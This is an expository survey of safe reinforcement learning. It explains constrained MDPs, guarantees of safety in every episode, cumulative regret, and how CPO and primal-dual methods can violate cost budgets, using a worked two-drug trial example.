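# Safety Throughout Learning and Cumulative Regret Bounds in Safe Reinforcement Learning

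## Learning under a cost budget: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make decisions from the results of its own actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on those actions. For example, a treatment rule must not cause too many side effects, and a self-driving car must not cross the middle of the road. Many methods satisfy such limits only after training, or only approximately during it. In a stricter setting, the algorithm must stay within the limits from its first episode, when it still has little information about its environment. Theorems for this setting guarantee safety in every episode and also bound cumulative regret, the total reward that the algorithm forgoes while it learns.

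### States, actions and the need to explore

At each step, the algorithm, or learner, observes a state (a patient's test results, the position of a robot arm), picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This model is called a Markov decision process. The learner has K episodes, each a run of H steps from a fresh start.

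A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The learner follows one policy, π_k, throughout episode k, and can use what it observed to choose a different one for the next episode. Because the total reward varies by chance from episode to episode, theorists compare policies by their expected reward. The expected reward of a policy π, written V_r(π), is the average total reward per episode that it would earn over infinitely many episodes.

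If the learner knew the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, it could calculate the best policy. It does not know them, and it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, illustrate this with a doctor, who observes how patients respond to one treatment but never how the same patients would have responded to another. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) argues for exploring on the grounds that an algorithm that always chooses option 1 cannot find out whether option 2 is better. The learner therefore has to use some episodes to try actions whose results it cannot foresee. A bad experiment in a computer game may only lose a few points, but an experiment on a hospital ward can do harm that a low score does not capture.

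### A budget for cost

The standard remedy is to count harm separately. Each step then yields a cost as well as a reward. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give everyday pairs of the two, such as a drug's effect on a symptom and its side effects, or the attention that an app's notifications win and the chance that customers tire of them and opt out. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

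maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

where V_c(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under π, and b is the budget. A policy is safe, or feasible, if V_c(π) ≤ b. The best safe policy is π⋆. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field.

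The budget limits the average cost, so a safe policy can still exceed it on a given occasion. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025) state this explicitly in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*. Their guarantee applies to the probabilities that the learner fixes before it draws an action, but the action drawn, or the cost that follows, can exceed the limit. They illustrate this with a clinical trial in which a conservative treatment of known risk is the safe option.

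The running example is a small version of such a trial, with one decision per episode and a budget of b = 0.35. Action B, the baseline, is a mild, well-understood drug with expected reward 0.2 and expected cost 0.1. Action F is a stronger drug with expected reward 0.9 and expected cost 0.6. If the cost is 1 when the patient has an adverse reaction and 0 otherwise, then B causes a reaction in 10% of patients and F in 60%.

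Suppose a policy plays F with probability p and B otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.5p and its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7p. Both rise with p, so the best safe policy has the largest p that keeps the expected cost within the budget of 0.35. This is p = 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 0.55.

Later sections use two margins. The baseline margin d is the budget minus the known cost of the baseline, here 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. The Slater margin ρ is the budget minus the lowest cost any policy can achieve. Nothing in this example has a lower cost than B, so ρ is also 0.25. In larger problems, an undiscovered policy may well have a lower cost than the baseline, and then ρ exceeds d.

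### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Without randomising, the policy in the example must always choose B or always choose F. Only B is safe, and the reward falls from 0.55 to 0.2. In an ordinary decision process, randomising never improves on the best deterministic policy, because the reward of a mixture is an average of the rewards of the policies in it. With a budget it can help, because the policy with the highest reward may exceed the budget on its own but stay within it when used only part of the time. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) note in *DOPE* that a CMDP may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy. Kushwaha and colleagues link randomising to the presence of several constraints, which is too narrow, because it helps in the example with only one. For problems with a single decision per episode, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) show in *Stochastic Bandits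 with Linear Constraints* that some optimal policy mixes at most m + 1 actions under m constraints, and so at most two under one constraint.

Randomising has drawbacks. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) opens with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost budget is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. The best randomised policy is easy to compute when the environment is known and not too large. If a policy is described by how often it visits each combination of state and action, expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies. The problem then becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation for which fast solvers exist.

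Subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward gives an ordinary problem, but in the example no penalty singles out the half-and-half policy. A penalty of λ per unit of cost gives B the score 0.2 − 0.1λ and F the score 0.9 − 0.6λ. When λ is below 1.4, the best policy is always F, which is unsafe, and when λ is above 1.4, it is always B. At exactly 1.4, every mixture of the two scores 0.06, including the unsafe ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn against this shortcut under the name "scalarization fallacy". They also point out that the best policy in a CMDP can depend on where episodes start, whereas an ordinary decision process has a policy that is best from every state.

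### Cumulative regret

So far the numbers were known. A learner has to find them out, and cumulative regret measures what the finding out costs in reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the standard definition:

Reg(K) = [V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_1)] + [V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_2)] + … + [V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_K)].

Each bracket is the expected reward of the best safe policy minus that of the policy played. The benchmark in the example is therefore 0.55, even though an unsafe policy would achieve 0.9.

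A learner that always plays B is safe in every episode, but each episode adds 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 to its regret. (This equals the budget only by coincidence.) Its regret is 350 after 1,000 episodes and 700 after 2,000, and it learns nothing about F. A safety guarantee alone is therefore not enough to distinguish this learner from a good one.

A learner that always plays F has a regret of 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35 per episode, or −350 after 1,000 episodes, so it easily satisfies any upper bound on regret. Yet every episode costs 0.6, which exceeds the budget by 0.25. Regret alone does not reveal these violations, and this learner even has lower regret than one that stays within the budget.

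Neither of these learners uses any data, so the two claims are only useful together. Safety also makes regret a more reliable measure. No safe policy earns more than π⋆, so if every policy played is safe, no term in the sum can be negative and the learner cannot offset poor performance with reward from unsafe policies. Bura and colleagues define regret with the condition that the policy is safe in every episode, as do Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Wendl and colleagues explain that the two requirements differ because poor performance is tolerable while the algorithm learns, but unsafe behaviour is not.

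Published algorithms have offered either safety throughout learning or low regret, but not both. Bura and colleagues list AlwaysSafe, which avoids violations but has no regret guarantee. Liu and colleagues list several earlier methods that have small regret, but whose bounds on constraint violation grow as fast as their bounds on regret. The way violations are added up matters a good deal, because low-cost episodes can hide high-cost ones in a total.

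### Confidence, optimism and pessimism

To do better than always playing B, the learner must play F before it has an exact value for the cost of F. It can, however, compute a confidence interval for that cost. Suppose it has given F to 100 patients and 60 of them had a reaction. For n independent observations between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true mean is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed average with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is an error probability that the designer picks. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this distance, called the confidence radius, is about 0.14, so the confidence interval for the cost of F runs from 0.46 to 0.74.

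The radius shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. It is much less sensitive to the error probability δ. Reducing δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, widens the radius only from 0.14 to 0.20. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) uses this pattern as the main condition for a single analysis that covers a family of algorithms.

A learner in a larger problem needs many intervals in every episode, for the rewards, the costs and the transition probabilities. The confidence set contains every model of the environment that fits inside these intervals. The confidence event occurs when the true environment lies in this set in every episode, and the proofs assume that it does. To make this event likely, one splits the error probability δ among all the intervals. Liu and colleagues do this by using log(16|S|²|A|HK/δ) in their radius, where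 |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Because the logarithm grows slowly, guarding against millions of possible errors widens the intervals only a little.

The learner can use the confidence set in two ways. The first is optimism, which means judging rewards by the model in the set that predicts the highest reward. A rarely tried action has a wide interval with a high upper end, so the learner tends to try it. Either the action turns out to be good, or the new data lower the upper end.

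Pessimism means judging costs by the worst model in the set. In the example, the learner treats the cost of F as 0.74. Since B's cost is known to be 0.1, the learner can choose F at most 39% of the time, and the true cost of this policy is about 0.30, which is within the budget. A learner that was optimistic about cost would treat the cost of F as 0.46 and could choose F 69% of the time, at a true cost of about 0.44, which exceeds the budget. Bura and colleagues make the general point that a policy can fit the budget in the most favourable model and exceed it in the real environment.

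Liu and colleagues combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost in the OptPess-LP algorithm. They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, all K policies are safe and the regret is Õ(√K). With δ = 0.05, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that any policy in the run is unsafe or that the regret exceeds the bound. The notation Õ(√K) means at most a constant times √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode. Always playing B does not achieve this bound, because its regret grows in proportion to K. The theorem also assumes that a strictly safe policy is known in advance, because the algorithm has no data before the first episode.

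In the bound of Liu and colleagues, however, the notation hides a constant that grows with the number of states, the episode length and the inverse of the baseline margin. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it stayed on the baseline policy for long stretches, and its regret kept growing linearly over a large number of samples, much as it would for a learner that always plays B.

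## What it means for every episode of learning to be safe

Liu and colleagues write the safety half of their guarantee as a single inequality:

P( V_c(π_k) ≤ b for all k ≤ K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The requirement that every episode of learning be safe is sometimes called zero constraint violation. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call it episode-wise safety in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. The exact wording matters because several similar-sounding guarantees allow a learner to do a great deal of harm before it finds a good policy.

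### The inequality, piece by piece

V_c(π_k) is the expected cost of π_k in the true environment, not the realised cost that the learner recorded in episode k. Nobody observes the expected cost directly. If the learner changes its policy after every episode, the data contain only one realised cost per policy, which is too little to tell whether a particular policy was safe, so the assurance has to come from the proof.

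A policy is unsafe if its expected cost exceeds b by any amount. A policy with an expected cost of 0.351 is therefore unsafe, just as F is at 0.6, and low-cost episodes earlier in the run do not offset the excess.

"For all k ≤ K" includes the first episode, hence the need for a policy already known to be safe.

The inequality contains two kinds of chance. The expectation inside V_c averages over the possible outcomes of a new episode under a fixed policy. The probability P concerns the data from earlier episodes, which determine the learner's policy. Suppose that only 42 of the first 100 patients on F have a reaction, where 60 would be typical. The upper end of the confidence interval for F's cost is then about 0.56, below the true cost of 0.6. A pessimistic learner would give F to about 55% of patients, at a true expected cost of about 0.37. This policy is unsafe even though the learner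 followed its rule correctly, because the sample was unrepresentative. The error probability δ limits how often this can happen.

### Weaker claims that sound similar

A learner could alternate between the two drugs, playing B in odd episodes and F in even ones. Its average policy, which plays the policy from a randomly chosen past episode, has an expected cost of 0.35 and an expected reward of 0.55. The best safe policy has the same figures, yet every second episode exceeds the budget by 0.25. If training stops after an even episode, the final policy is F. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for robots, which run a single policy after training rather than an average of all the policies tried. They aim for guarantees about the last policy, which also differ from a guarantee of safety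 in every episode.

A claim that the limit policy is safe allows even more. A learner could give F to the first 1,000 patients and then switch permanently to the best safe policy, and its limit policy would still be safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that policies trained with Lagrangian (or primal-dual) methods, which adjust a penalty on cost as they learn, may exceed the cost limit while the penalty is still adapting. A claim that the returned policy is safe likewise doesn't restrict what the learner tried before returning it.

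In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) call safety of the final policy alone "safe convergence" and safety during training "safe exploration", and observe that people commonly conflate the two. Safe convergence can be enough when training takes place in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, but it does little to protect the first 1,000 patients in a trial, who are treated while the policy is still learning.

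Zero violation implies the weaker claims, but none of them implies zero violation. If every policy played has an expected cost of at most b, then the average of their expected costs is also at most b, and so is the expected cost of the returned policy, provided that it is one of those played.

Because "for all k" is inside the probability, the guarantee covers all episodes jointly. This is stronger than guaranteeing that each policy, taken separately, is safe with probability 95%. With that weaker guarantee, a learner plays five unsafe policies in 100 episodes on average, and if failures are independent, the chance that all 100 are safe is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Under the joint guarantee with δ = 0.05, that chance is at least 95%.

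Real failures are rarely independent, because the learner reuses its data and one misleading sample can make many later policies unsafe. In the extreme case, all 100 policies fail together or none does, and the separate guarantee is as good as the joint one. The degree of dependence usually can't be proved, so proofs use the union bound instead. Under this bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Allowing each episode a failure probability of 0.05% therefore keeps the total for 100 episodes within 5%. The confidence radius depends only weakly on the error probability, so it needs to be only somewhat wider for the joint guarantee.

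Dividing δ equally requires the designer to know K in advance, and K does appear in the radius that Liu and colleagues use. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement by giving each later episode a smaller share of the error probability. They define an algorithm as δ-safe if, with probability at least 1−δ, its policy meets the limits at every time step, however long the run lasts. For an episode that begins at time step t, the chance that the true environment lies outside the confidence set is at most about 0.61δ/t². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, the total stays within δ. Their setting is easier in one respect, because the learner knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only the rewards and costs.

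### Cases that strain the definition

A policy can count as safe and still crash often, because safety here is judged by expected cost. If a delivery robot crashes in 30% of episodes, with a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is 0.3, which is within a budget of 0.35. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot would crash about 300 times and still have zero violation.

A defender of the definition would argue that the budget already sets the acceptable risk. With costs of 0 and 1, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, so whoever set b = 0.35 accepted up to a 35% chance of a crash in each episode. Someone who finds that unacceptable can choose a smaller b. A limit on the realised cost of every episode may also be impossible to meet. Even drug B causes a reaction in 10% of patients, so no policy in the trial can keep every patient's realised cost below 0.35. The limit on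 expected cost also restrains realised harm over many episodes. If every policy in a run of 1,000 episodes is safe, the chance of more than 389 crashes is at most 5%, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data.

These are good replies for moderate budgets and costs of a fixed size. Very small budgets are harder because the learner has to show that a policy meets them. Estimating a crash probability to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million observations under Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05. With sharper inequalities for rare events, the learner needs far fewer observations, but still thousands.

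A more basic difficulty is that expected cost doesn't distinguish frequent small costs from rare large ones. A policy that costs 0.3 in every episode has the same expected cost as one that costs 30 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes two alternatives that separate such policies. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1% of episodes, that average is 0.3 under the first policy and 30 under the second. The framework can accommodate both constraints, but the theorem of Liu and colleagues covers only expected cost.

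Wendl and colleagues use realised cost within the algorithm. During an episode, their learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of what a safe fallback policy would still incur, and switches to the fallback when the sum reaches the budget. The forecast is an average, so bad luck after the switch can still push the realised cost over the budget. Their theorem also limits expected cost rather than realised cost.

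The guarantee can fail with probability up to δ. The inequality then allows the learner to play F, or the most harmful policy available, in every episode, which can push the overall average cost above the budget. Suppose that every policy the learner plays costs exactly 0.35 when the guarantee holds and 1 when it fails, with δ = 0.05. Before the run begins, the expected cost of an episode is 0.95 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.38.

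The usual defence is that δ can be tiny. Liu and colleagues describe the probability of success as arbitrarily high, and reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million only doubles the confidence radius. A designer can also aim slightly below the true budget. In the example, a working budget of 0.315 brings the overall average back under 0.35.

Large errors are also much less likely than small ones. If the radius corresponds to δ = 0.05, the chance that an estimate misses the true value by more than twice the radius is below one in a million. Bad luck in sampling is therefore unlikely to cause a total collapse, although the inequality does not rule it out. But δ accounts only for this kind of bad luck, so the true probability of failure can be far higher if the environment changes during the run or breaks another assumption of the theorem.

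The safety constraint doesn't limit harms that the cost function omits. Suppose F also damages some patients' livers, but the cost function counts only immediate reactions. Every policy in the run can then meet the definition of safety, however much liver damage it causes. If the drugs that damage the liver also earn more reward, the learner will tend to choose them.

Ray and colleagues discuss a general form of this criticism. Errors in designing cost functions can produce unsafe behaviour, so constraints may only move the alignment problem (making a system behave as its users intend) rather than solve it. They reply that methods for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. They conjecture that learned constraints would transfer between tasks better than reward functions. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward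 function for assembling one product may help little with the next. If they are right, designers should miss fewer harms. The objection still applies to any harm the designers miss, because the theorem takes the cost function as given.

### Constrained policy optimisation: close to the budget at each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is an influential earlier method whose guarantee readers can easily mistake for a guarantee of zero violation. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* for neural network policies, in problems too large for linear programming, and wanted to avoid fixed penalties because they are hard to set. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

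Two papers describe the safety of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) inconsistently, and the mathematics supports the more cautious wording in each. The abstract of "Constrained Policy Optimization" offers guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but the paper later drops the "near" and says that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. Zheng and Ratliff write in their introduction that CPO and related methods are only approximately safe, and only after enough learning, but their review of earlier work calls CPO safe during learning.

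CPO uses data from the current policy π_k to estimate the cost of a candidate policy that it has never run. It adds a correction to the estimated cost of π_k. For the states that π_k visits, the correction measures how much extra cost would follow if the candidate chose one action and π_k chose all later ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an estimate of this kind has the correct value and slope at π_k. The estimate becomes less accurate for candidates further from π_k, because they visit different states.

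CPO therefore considers only candidates in a trust region around π_k. Their action probabilities may differ from those of π_k by at most η on average, as measured by a quantity called KL divergence. Among the candidates whose estimated cost is within the budget, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2η) · γε / (1−γ)².

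Here costs accumulate over an unlimited number of steps, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The number ε is the largest change in expected cost from letting the new policy choose one action in any state.

The term after b can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, it is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound rules out no policies once ε exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy safe by counting the worst-case error against the budget in advance. They do not use it, because its steps could be very small when γ is close to 1.

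The practical algorithm adds further approximations. It treats the cost estimate as a linear function of the network's parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one, and it computes both from a finite sample of episodes. It then shortens the step until the new policy meets the constraint, but checks this with estimates from the same sample. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that the approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a step purely to reduce cost. For a margin of safety, Achiam and colleagues also add to the cost a learned prediction of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

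CPO's bound does not guarantee zero violation, because it allows an overshoot above b. The bound also applies to exact averages, so it includes neither a probability δ that a sample misleads the learner nor a joint probability over all updates. CPO has a step for repairing unsafe policies because its designers expected some policies to be unsafe. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) states that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinitely many samples. Even that claim is too strong, since unlimited data would remove the sampling error but not the overshoot in the bound.

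### Violations during CPO's training

In the original experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit on simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered objects. A primal-dual method with the same kind of trust region repeatedly overshot or undershot the limit. Most of these comparisons used the cost with the safety factor added. When Achiam and colleagues removed the factor and looked at the true cost, CPO was still nearly within the limit.

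Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, reported much worse results. They tested CPO on 18 simulated tasks in Safety Gym, in which robots move among hazards and fragile objects. The budget was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. CPO exceeded this budget on nearly all of the tasks, which the researchers attribute to approximation errors. At the end of training, its average excess was 59% of that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores unsafe steps. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO's excess was slightly larger than PPO's. A primal-dual version of TRPO, the trust-region method that CPO extends, had an average excess of about 2% of PPO's, but it earned less than half as much reward as CPO.

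Ray and colleagues infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also ran CPO without the learned safety factor, which may explain part of the difference. Other researchers have since found similar failures on two tasks in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) and on all four tasks in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023). Milosevic and colleagues explain that CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit because its estimates of extra cost are noisy and the constraint has no effect on an update until the policy is close to the boundary.

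CPO can still be a clear improvement on ignoring costs. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), it caused fewer violations during training than TRPO, whether or not TRPO's reward included a cost penalty, but it learned more slowly. On a blending task in *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning problems, CPO's violations of the inventory limits quickly fell to zero, but its violations of a rule on flows in and out rose during training and settled at a substantial level.

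Newer methods have similar problems. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the budget. P3O, which turns CPO's constraint into a penalty, learned fastest on most tasks, but when training a simulated humanoid it exceeded the limit by more than the budget itself on average. On two navigation tasks, every method noticeably violated the limit because the learner first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe. Ray and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that standard methods that learn without a model of the environment or a memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

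## Adding up violations: totals that cancel and totals that do not

Most algorithms for CMDPs come without a guarantee that every episode is safe. Their theorems instead bound the total violation over a run, and it matters how that total treats episodes that stay below the budget. A weak total counts them as negative:

[V_c(π_1) − b] + [V_c(π_2) − b] + … + [V_c(π_K) − b].

A strong total counts them as zero. If [x]₊ stands for the larger of x and 0, the strong violation is

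[V_c(π_1) − b]₊ + [V_c(π_2) − b]₊ + … + [V_c(π_K) − b]₊.

Regret has the same two versions. Reg(K), defined earlier, is the weak one. Strong regret sums [V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_k)]₊, so an episode that earns more than the best safe policy does not reduce it.

Suppose a learner in the drug trial plays F with probability 0.8 in odd episodes and 0.2 in even ones. Its expected costs are 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.15 above and 0.15 below the budget. Its expected rewards are 0.76 and 0.34, or 0.21 above and 0.21 below that of the best safe policy. After 1,000 episodes both weak totals are zero, the same as for a learner that plays the best safe policy throughout. But the 500 odd episodes each exceeded the budget by 0.15, so the strong violation is 75. The 500 even episodes each fell 0.21 short of the best safe policy's reward, so the strong regret is 105.

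Replacing negative terms with zero never lowers a sum, so any bound on a strong total also holds for the weak one. The example shows that the reverse is not true. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a strong total also limits how many episodes can be seriously unsafe. If the strong violation is at most √K, then at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. For ε = 0.05, that is at most 2,000 episodes in a run of 10,000 (20%) and 20,000 in a run of a million (2%). With a weak total of zero, half of all episodes can be unsafe, however long the run.

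Bounds on weak regret and strong violation together also bound strong regret, so it needs no separate treatment. A policy can earn more than π⋆ only by exceeding the budget, and the extra reward is at most λ⋆ times the excess cost, where λ⋆ is the penalty per unit of cost at which the best safe policy is also a best policy for the penalised reward. In the trial, λ⋆ is 1.4, the penalty at which F and B score the same. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, use this fact to show that strong regret is at most the weak regret plus λ⋆ times the strong violation. For the alternating learner, this bound is 0 + 1.4 × 75 = 105, which equals its strong regret.

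### How a price on cost makes policies oscillate

The alternating learner may look contrived, but a popular family of algorithms behaves much like it. Primal-dual methods put a price λ on cost and repeat two steps:

1. Score each action by its reward minus λ times its cost, and shift the policy (the primal variable) towards actions with higher scores.
2. Change the price (the dual variable) in proportion to the excess cost: λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η[V_c(π_k) − b]), where η is the learning rate.

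The Lagrange multiplier rises after a violation and falls when there is slack. The method is appealing because the policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with no constraint to handle.

Suppose the learner in the trial starts with a price of 0 and gives F to half the patients. Assume also that it knows all rewards and costs exactly, so that estimation error plays no part in the oscillation. At a price of 0, F scores higher than B, so the probability of F rises. This pushes the cost above the budget, and the price starts to rise too. The probability of F keeps growing until the price reaches 1.4. The policy is most dangerous at that point, so the price keeps rising. Above 1.4, B scores higher and the learner moves back towards it, but the price continues to rise until the cost is back down to the budget. The price is then at its peak, and it pushes the probability of F far below one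 half. Slack builds up, the price falls, and the cycle repeats.

A common policy step multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of η times its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With this version and small steps, the probability of F in the trial swings between about 0.04 and 0.96. Since η scales both the policy step and the price step, a larger learning rate moves the learner around the loop faster but does not shrink the loop.

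The average over the run behaves much better. During one full loop the price returns to its starting value. Each change in price is η times that episode's excess cost, so the excesses over the loop must add up to zero and the average cost equals the budget. Adding up the price updates from a starting price of 0 gives the general relation

weak violation after K episodes ≤ λ_{K+1}/η.

The Lagrange multiplier is therefore η times the running total of the weak violation. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess per episode shrinks to zero. The update does not use the strong violation, which in the trial keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

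### The question Efroni and colleagues left open

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguished the two kinds of total for CMDPs and warned that weak totals allow "error cancellations". They analysed four algorithms, two based on linear programming and two on Lagrange multipliers.

In each episode, the linear-programming method OptCMDP finds the best policy that fits the budget in the most favourable model in the confidence set. Because this model is optimistic about cost as well as reward, the policy may exceed the budget in the true environment. The excess is at most the error in the learner's cost estimate for that policy. These errors shrink roughly like 1/√k as data accumulate, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is less than 2√K. The proof never uses slack from one episode to offset a violation in another, so it yields Õ(√K) bounds on both strong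 regret and strong violation.

The difficulty is the size of the linear program, which has about |S|²|A|H variables. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is 200 million variables, and the learner has to solve a new program in every episode. A smaller variant, OptCMDP-bonus, reduces the number to |S||A|H, or 200,000 here. Lagrangian methods avoid these programs, but Efroni and colleagues could prove Õ(√K) bounds for them only on the weak totals. They believed this limitation came from the methods rather than from their analysis, because the underlying optimisation methods have similarly weak guarantees. Whether any Lagrangian method could achieve a strong bound remained open, which mattered in practice because many of the algorithms in use were of this type.

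### Stopping the oscillation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2023 with OptAug-CMDP. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces the fixed price per unit of cost with a charge that gets steeper as the cost rises. Written for rewards, the learner maximises

V_r(π) − (1/(2η)) · [λ + η(V_c(π) − b)]₊².

No fixed Lagrange multiplier makes the half-and-half policy the only best choice, but the quadratic penalty can make a mixture uniquely optimal. In the trial, again using exact values, with η = 10 and a starting multiplier of 0, the first policy gives F to 78% of patients and has a constraint cost of 0.49. The multiplier then rises to 1.4, and every later policy gives F to exactly half the patients. Convergence is less abrupt when the environment is unknown, but OptAug-CMDP still achieves Õ(√K) strong regret and strong violation.

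To do so, the learner has to run a longer procedure in each episode that solves a sequence of simpler problems, because dynamic programming alone is no longer enough. It also needs to know a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on that policy's safety margin. It plays only this policy during a preliminary phase, until the data are good enough for the proof to work. Afterwards it estimates costs optimistically, so it may play unsafe policies even though it already knows a safe one.

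In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a known safe policy and kept the computationally light updates of the primal-dual method. Their algorithm adds regularisation, which discourages extreme values of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. It adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, weighted by a small number τ. At every update, it shrinks the multiplier by a fraction ητ before adding the latest excess cost. This shrinking damps the swings, so the policy and multiplier spiral towards a fixed point instead of looping.

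But the fixed point is slightly unsafe. The damping keeps shrinking the price, so only a continuing violation can hold it steady. At the fixed point, the excess cost equals τ times the price. In the trial, τ = 0.1 leads to a policy that gives F to about 74% of patients, at a cost of 0.47. With τ = 0.01, the share is about 53% and the cost 0.364. A smaller τ reduces this bias but also weakens the damping. The best compromise in the proof gives Õ(K^0.93) for both strong totals. This was the first strong bound below linear growth for an efficient primal-dual method in an unknown CMDP. It is weak in practical terms, because halving the bound on the average violation per episode takes over 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.

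Müller and colleagues also tested whether cancellation occurs in practice. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which high reward tended to go with poor safety. They tried six settings of each algorithm and reported the best. The unregularised primal-dual method kept crossing the limit throughout the run, and they conclude that its strong regret grows linearly. Different learning rates changed how often it oscillated but not how far. Even so, its weak totals were better than those of the regularised method. Its weak regret could be negative, because its policies earned more than the best safe policy while being unsafe on average.

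The regularised method stabilised, but with parameters that the researchers chose by experiment. With the theorem's values, any benefit would have appeared only after very many episodes. Tran and colleagues saw a similar stabilising effect in a synthetic problem with linear structure.

### Prices without a memory

The oscillation depends on the Lagrange multiplier carrying over past violations. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CPD-PO, an algorithm that instead sets the multiplier afresh in each episode. The multiplier is zero if an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the budget, and (H+1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the Slater margin.

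In the trial, H = 1 and ρ = 0.25, so the high penalty coefficient is 8. A policy that exceeds the budget by 0.1 earns at most 0.14 more reward than the best safe policy, but incurs a penalty of 0.8. A safe policy incurs no penalty and earns at most 0.55. Apart from estimation errors, no policy can therefore score above 0.55, so a learner cannot offset a shortfall in one episode with a surplus in another. Since every episode's shortfall is zero or positive, a bound on the ordinary sum of shortfalls also bounds their strong total. An unsafe policy falls short by at least 8 − 1.4 = 6.6 times its excess cost, so a small total shortfall implies a small strong violation.

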